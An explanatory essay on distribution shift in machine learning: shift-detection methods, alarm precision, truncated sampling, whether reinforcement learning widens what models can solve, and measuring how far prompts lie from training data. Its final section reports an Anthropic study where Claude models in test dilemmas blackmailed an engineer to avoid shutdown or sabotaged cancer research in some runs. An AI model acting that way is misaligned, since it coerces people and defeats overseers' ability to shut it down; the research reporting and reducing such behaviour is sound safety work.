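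A detected shift is harmful if it makes the model's predictions worse, but a shift that is easy to detect isn't necessarily harmful. Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts an outcome from two variables and ignores a third. If the third variable changes completely, any reasonable two-sample test will detect the shift, but the predictions stay just as good. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects on a turntable, using views from one half of the rotation, and tested it on views from the other half. The shift was easy to detect, but the classifier's accuracy didn't suffer.

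To judge whether a shift harmed a model's accuracy, Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones. They then checked the model's predictions against correct labels for only the images the classifier most confidently called new. This takes far fewer labels than checking the whole batch, but these images aren't a random sample, so the error rate on them may overstate the harm to the rest.

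*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that learns many plausible versions of a network's final layer. For each batch, D3M finds the version whose predictions differ most often from the deployed model's. It raises an alarm if they differ more often than is usual on familiar batches. A change in something the model ignores should leave this rate unchanged.

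The researchers tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 (CIFAR-10.1), and tissue images from different hospitals (Camelyon17). The table gives the share of 50-input batches that triggered an alarm, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, needs the training data and retrains models during monitoring.

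| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with a learned kernel | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Two-sample classifier | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Detectron | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |

With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, the two general tests raised alarms less often than the allowed false-alarm rate, so they did not detect the shift. The disagreement-based methods did well there because they are sensitive mainly to changes near the model's decision boundaries. D3M's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33 on the heart disease data.

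Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. Its performance hardly fell in later half-year periods, and D3M raised few alarms, while other tests raised more. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested on older patients, performance clearly fell and all the methods detected the shift.

No method that uses only inputs can detect every harmful change. Suppose a new treatment that isn't in the records halves the death rate among patients who otherwise look the same. The model's predictions of death risk are now far too high, but neither its inputs nor its disagreements have changed. D3M's guarantees therefore depend on assumptions about how the correct answers relate to the inputs.

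The cause of a shift also matters. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. For example, recorded incomes might fall because poorer customers have arrived, or because a program has started to store monthly incomes as annual ones. The inputs could look the same in both cases, but the recorded incomes are correct only in the first. The method reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known answers and measures the model's performance. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of the model's current performance and of how much a repair would help.

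A few correct labels can replace some of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses predicted labels for most inputs and corrects them with a small labelled sample. Suppose the predicted labels imply an error rate of 6% over 100,000 inputs, but on 500 randomly chosen inputs with correct labels, the true error rate is 3 percentage points higher than the predicted one. The corrected estimate is then 9%. This correction is valid even if the predicted labels are poor, but less precise.

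### How many alarms are right?

Whether a developer should believe an alarm depends on how common foreign inputs are. Suppose 1% of inputs are foreign, and a detector catches 80% of them while also flagging 5% of familiar inputs, as under the usual 95% cutoff. Out of 100,000 inputs, it correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 foreign ones and wrongly flags 4,950 of the 99,000 familiar ones. The share of alarms that are right is

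$$\frac{800}{800 + 4{,}950} \approx 14\%$$

For half the alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag only about 0.8% of familiar inputs while still catching 80% of foreign ones. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common foreign inputs are.

Tests on batches have the same problem. A team that tests one batch a day at the 5% level can expect about 18 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. If a shift is present on 1% of days and the test has 90% power, only about 15% of its alarms are correct. Nguyen and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, where people stop responding because too many alarms are false. Lowering the level to 0.1% reduces false alarms to about one every three years. Keeping 90% power for the shift from N(0, 1) to N(0.1, 1) then takes about 2,090 inputs per batch instead of 1,050.

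Counting alarms can help detect a population shift even when most of the alarms are false. In the example with 1% foreign inputs, the detector flags 5.75% of all inputs, compared with 5% when none are foreign. About 9,400 inputs are enough to detect this increase with 90% power, although 86% of the alarms are false. But the increase doesn't show that foreign inputs have arrived, since a slight change in the familiar population could also raise the share to 5.75%.

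## Does the difficulty disappear when the data are text?

Text avoids one problem with continuous data, because an individual string can have a positive probability. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The probability of a string is the product of these probabilities. This calculation involves no volume, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of coordinates.

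But the nominal support of a language model does not help distinguish familiar text from foreign text, because it contains nearly every string. At each step, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, as in an image classifier. The probability $p_v$ of a token $v$ is proportional to an exponential, which is never zero, so every token has a positive probability, and so does every finite string that the generation rules permit. (Developers can exclude a token by setting its score to minus infinity.) With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the support contains about $10^{470}$ strings of 100 tokens, including gibberish.

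Training also discourages a model from giving any word zero probability. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, point out that each observed word with predicted probability $p$ adds $-\log p$ to the loss, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. A model therefore does better if it keeps a little probability on every word, in case that word turns up.

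A single string has a well-defined probability, but it is usually too small to be useful. If each token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is about $10^{-60}$, and nobody will ever sample it twice. The useful quantity is the total probability of a group of strings, such as all correct answers to a question. Someone has to decide which strings belong together, just as someone had to decide whether to count dogs and cats by breed or by species.

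### Truncated sampling

Developers rarely sample from the full softmax distribution, because its tail spoils long texts. If unsuitable tokens have a total probability of 1% at each step, a 500-token text has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one. The model must then predict the next token from a context unlike anything in training, so errors can build up.

Truncated sampling sets the probability of some tokens to zero at each step and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1. Hewitt and colleagues call the remaining tokens the allowed set. The common rules for choosing this set closely match the definitions of effective support, with the number of tokens in place of volume.

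| Rule | Tokens kept at each step | Corresponding set |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | The $k$ most probable | Level set of fixed size |
| Top-p | The fewest that hold a share $p$ of the probability | Minimum-volume set |
| Epsilon | Those with probability above $\epsilon$ | Level set with a fixed threshold |
| Typical decoding | Those with $-\log p_v$ closest to the entropy, up to a share $p$ | Typical set |

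Each rule gives odd results in some contexts. After the word "Donald", the language model GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 96%, so top-p sampling at 95% excludes every other continuation. Epsilon sampling keeps the alternatives, but after the word "The", where thousands of words are plausible, it excludes too many. Hewitt and colleagues propose lowering the threshold when the entropy is high. Top-p can also keep too much. In an example from *Top-b* (Halder and Dabre, 2026), a model completing "2+2=" gives "4" a probability of only about 40%, and top-p at 90% keeps 14 tokens, including "5" and "1".

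Sampling that keeps most of the probability at each token can still exclude most of the probability over whole texts. Top-p at 95% can remove up to 5% of the probability at each step. If it removed the full 5% at every step of a 100-token passage, the passages that remained possible would hold only about 0.6% of the original probability.

Hewitt and colleagues interpret truncation as an attempt to recover the support of real language. They treat the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution, which gives many words zero probability, and a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. Under this assumption, any word with a high enough probability under the model must belong to the true support. But a word in the support can have a true probability arbitrarily close to zero, so, as they acknowledge, no allowed set smaller than the vocabulary is guaranteed to contain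 the whole support.

### Access at a probability resolution

The difference between possible and findable strings is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning. For mathematics and code, a model usually samples several answers to a question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. The nominal support can't settle the question, because it contained every correct answer that the rules permit before training began.

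Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, which they revised in October 2026, therefore define access at a resolution $\epsilon$. Let $s_p(x)$ be the probability that one sampled answer from model $p$ to question $x$ passes the check. The accessible questions are

$$A_\epsilon(p) = \{x : s_p(x) > \epsilon\}$$

This is an effective support made of questions, not strings. Nobody knows $s_p(x)$ exactly, so the researchers draw $n$ answers and record whether at least one is correct. For a question with success probability $s$, this happens with probability

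$$1 - (1-s)^n$$

A model that solves a question once in 1,000 tries on average has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples, and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. If all 8,192 samples are wrong, the model's success probability on that question could still be up to about 0.00037, at 95% confidence.

Whether a model appears able to solve a problem can depend on the number of samples. On a set of dice problems, a model called ProRL solved every question within 32 attempts. The model it was trained from solved 36% of them within 256 attempts and all of them within 8,192. If we had stopped at 256 attempts, reinforcement learning would seem to have made the other 64% solvable.

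The result also depends on the sampling method. Wu and colleagues used top-p sampling at 95%, so a correct answer that needs a token outside the allowed set has a probability of exactly zero in their tests, even though the softmax gives it a positive probability.

### What reinforcement learning gained and lost

Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2 with the model it was trained from on 3,404 questions about mathematics, science, facts, language and code, with up to thousands of attempts per question.

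| | Original model succeeds | Original model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained model succeeds** | 2,388 | 48 |
| **Trained model fails** | 175 | 793 |

Training therefore gained 48 questions and lost 175. However, single attempts became more reliable. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 54.5% to 65.4% for a model that the paper identifies only as ProRL-1.5B.

Some changes would occur by chance even if both models were equally good, because rare successes don't appear in every sample. But chance would produce about as many gains as losses. If each of the 223 changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split this uneven would be more than eight standard deviations from an even split.

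Lucky guesses are a more serious concern. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would succeed once in 1,000 tries on average and get 99.97% of the questions right at least once in 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their checks look only at the final answer. They also found that ProRL's answers varied less than the original model's, so the original model may have had more chances to be lucky. Lucky guesses can't easily explain the results on code, where a guess is very unlikely to pass. On three sets of coding problems, the earlier ProRL-1.5B-v1 lost 37 questions and gained 16.

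Reweighting alone would not cause these losses. If training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question, no question would become harder, and a 1,000-fold increase would raise a success probability of 0.001 to about 50%. Real training uses a limited number of samples, and it reinforces most often what the model already does most often. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that this concentrates probability on the most likely token at each step. The model may then stop trying a less common approach that some other question needs. In the paper's experiments, spreading part of the reinforcement over several of the most likely tokens improved success rates for both single attempts and 256 attempts.

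Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate solutions it is given, so the model doesn't have to find them first. Wu and colleagues compared it with a reinforcement learning method called DAPO, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and dataset. With 256 attempts per question, the model solved at least as many questions after fine-tuning as before on all six benchmarks, but solved fewer after DAPO on four. On olympiad problems, fine-tuning gained 49 questions and lost 25, while DAPO gained 25 and lost 61.

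DAPO was often better than fine-tuning when the model had only a few attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, DAPO solved 41% of questions at the first attempt and fine-tuning solved 36%. Within 256 attempts, DAPO solved 55% and fine-tuning solved 67%. Which method is better therefore depends on how many attempts the user can make and whether there is a way to identify the correct one.

### Other evidence from 2026

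Several other experiments showed the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt success of a 14-billion-parameter model by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its success within 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* that losses can extend to a different task. After they trained a model on mathematics, its single-attempt success at following instructions rose by 6.5 points, but its success within 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points.

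*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. They were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one training method and 98% with another. Where they changed, probability mostly moved between tokens that were already among the most likely.

A limit on the length of answers can make old abilities look new. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that 82% of the change in accuracy came from whether the model finished in time, in cases where the original model often ran out of tokens before answering. The trained model rarely solved problems that the original model had answered wrongly in all eight attempts. This result is more convincing because the standard for a new solution was lenient. Eight failures are weak evidence that a problem is out of reach, since the original model's probability of success could still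 be as high as 31%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on problems that the model almost never solves. In GRPO, a common method, the training signal for each answer is its reward minus the average reward of a group of answers to the same question, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer fails, all the rewards are zero and there is nothing to reinforce. With a success probability of 0.001 and groups of 16 answers, every answer fails in 98.4% of groups.

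A small amount of help can get training past this point. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered five models' average success within 256 attempts by 0.5 points. The paper also tested a method that added a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of each model's ability, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated both steps for three rounds. Success within 256 attempts rose to 9.8 points above that of the original models.

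Reinforcement learning can also reach new solutions without a teacher. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a small model on puzzles that replace groups of letters with single letters, using data they had generated. The training data contained only one-step replacements, and solving the harder puzzles that way took more than the 256 tokens allowed. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 puzzles on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such puzzles within 16 attempts.

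It did so by combining several steps into one, a shortcut absent from the training data. The training puzzles included many easier ones, which the model solved often enough for training to reinforce its correct answers. The shortcuts it learned also worked on harder puzzles. A problem can therefore become solvable even if training never samples a correct answer to it. The researchers found a similar effect when they trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to simplify logic circuits.

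*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a plausible way to reconcile these results. Qu measures how often a model produces complete solutions and, separately, whether it can carry out each step when the steps are arranged for it. If complete solutions already appear, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If the model knows the steps but almost never combines them correctly, the outcome depends on whether training ever samples a success. In experiments on three small models, some versions that had mastered every step still failed to improve with reinforcement learning until a little supervised training on combinations produced successes to reinforce.

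This could also explain why the pattern differs for models that use tools. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that the trained model's advantage grew with the number of attempts. Its tasks required several rounds of interaction and combinations of steps that the original model could not put together alone.

### Placing a prompt relative to the training data

The user of a language model has the opposite problem of judging whether an input resembles the training data. Developers of leading models rarely disclose those data, which can run to trillions of tokens. Abdulsalam and colleagues generated their own training data partly because, with an ordinary language model, it is usually unclear whether a new behaviour was absent from the training data, rare or already there. Voigt and colleagues could avoid this problem because they had listed every program. *Types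 of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* instead labelled texts by dataset or news category.

Even with a published corpus, we would still have to choose a distance between texts. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains at most $10^{13}$ different strings of 20 tokens, out of about $10^{94}$ possible ones. Many ordinary prompts of that length will therefore be new, so similar texts have to count as matches, as with images. But texts can be similar in several ways, including wording and meaning. "How do I kill a Python process?" shares most of its words with "How do I kill a python?" but is unrelated to it, while a French translation of the first question asks for the same thing in almost entirely different words.

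Researchers often compare texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts are close together. The neighbours of a prompt then depend on which network is used, just as the detection of foreign images depended on whether the features came from MAE or DINO.

The model's own probability for the prompt is a poor substitute because it falls as the text gets longer. An ordinary letter of 500 tokens can easily have a lower probability than ten tokens of nonsense. Dividing the log-probability by the length removes this effect but gives repetitive text a high score, because such text is easy to predict.

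Whether a prompt is in-distribution also depends on which training data we compare it with. Most language models learn first from a huge collection of documents (pretraining), then from example conversations, and then through reinforcement learning. A prompt can resemble the data from one of these stages but not another.

### How Anthropic judged the distance

A case from the AI company Anthropic shows how a developer with access to the training data makes this judgement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that places the company's Claude models in fictional ethical dilemmas, including one where the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, but in the test the model acts on its own through tools. The researchers concluded that the safety training did not cover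 such situations and that the model therefore fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

The researchers judged distance by describing the data and did not report a numerical measure. The set they considered close to the test contained similar dilemmas in which the AI itself is tempted. The set they considered far from it, called "difficult advice", contained chats in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma. They also used models whose pretraining ended before the company published the test, so these models could not have read about it, but their pretraining data could still have included similar stories. The researchers suspect the models learned from science fiction how an AI behaves in such a plot, so the test may have been much closer to the pretraining data than to the safety training.

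The table gives the share of test runs in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Close: the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Close: the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| Close: larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Far: the AI advises a user | 3 million | about 1% |

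On the original test, the far data worked as well as the best close data with about a twenty-eighth as many tokens. The two differed more in separate automated audits, where training on the close data didn't reduce misbehaviour. The model trained on difficult advice did best overall in an older version of those audits. After training on dilemmas similar to the test, a low score was therefore weaker evidence that the model would behave well in other situations, because it could have learned to handle that kind of dilemma and little else.

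The two sets also differed in how their responses were written. For the difficult advice, Claude rewrote each response to fit the company's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training, although the data were just as far from the test. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that useful training data need not resemble the test, but weaker evidence that distance itself made the improvement broader.

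Small changes in format also affected behaviour. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the prompt was named "Claude" than when it had another name, although the two prompts would be nearly identical by most measures of similarity. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to some of the training chats. The model never needed the tools, but its behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster during training.
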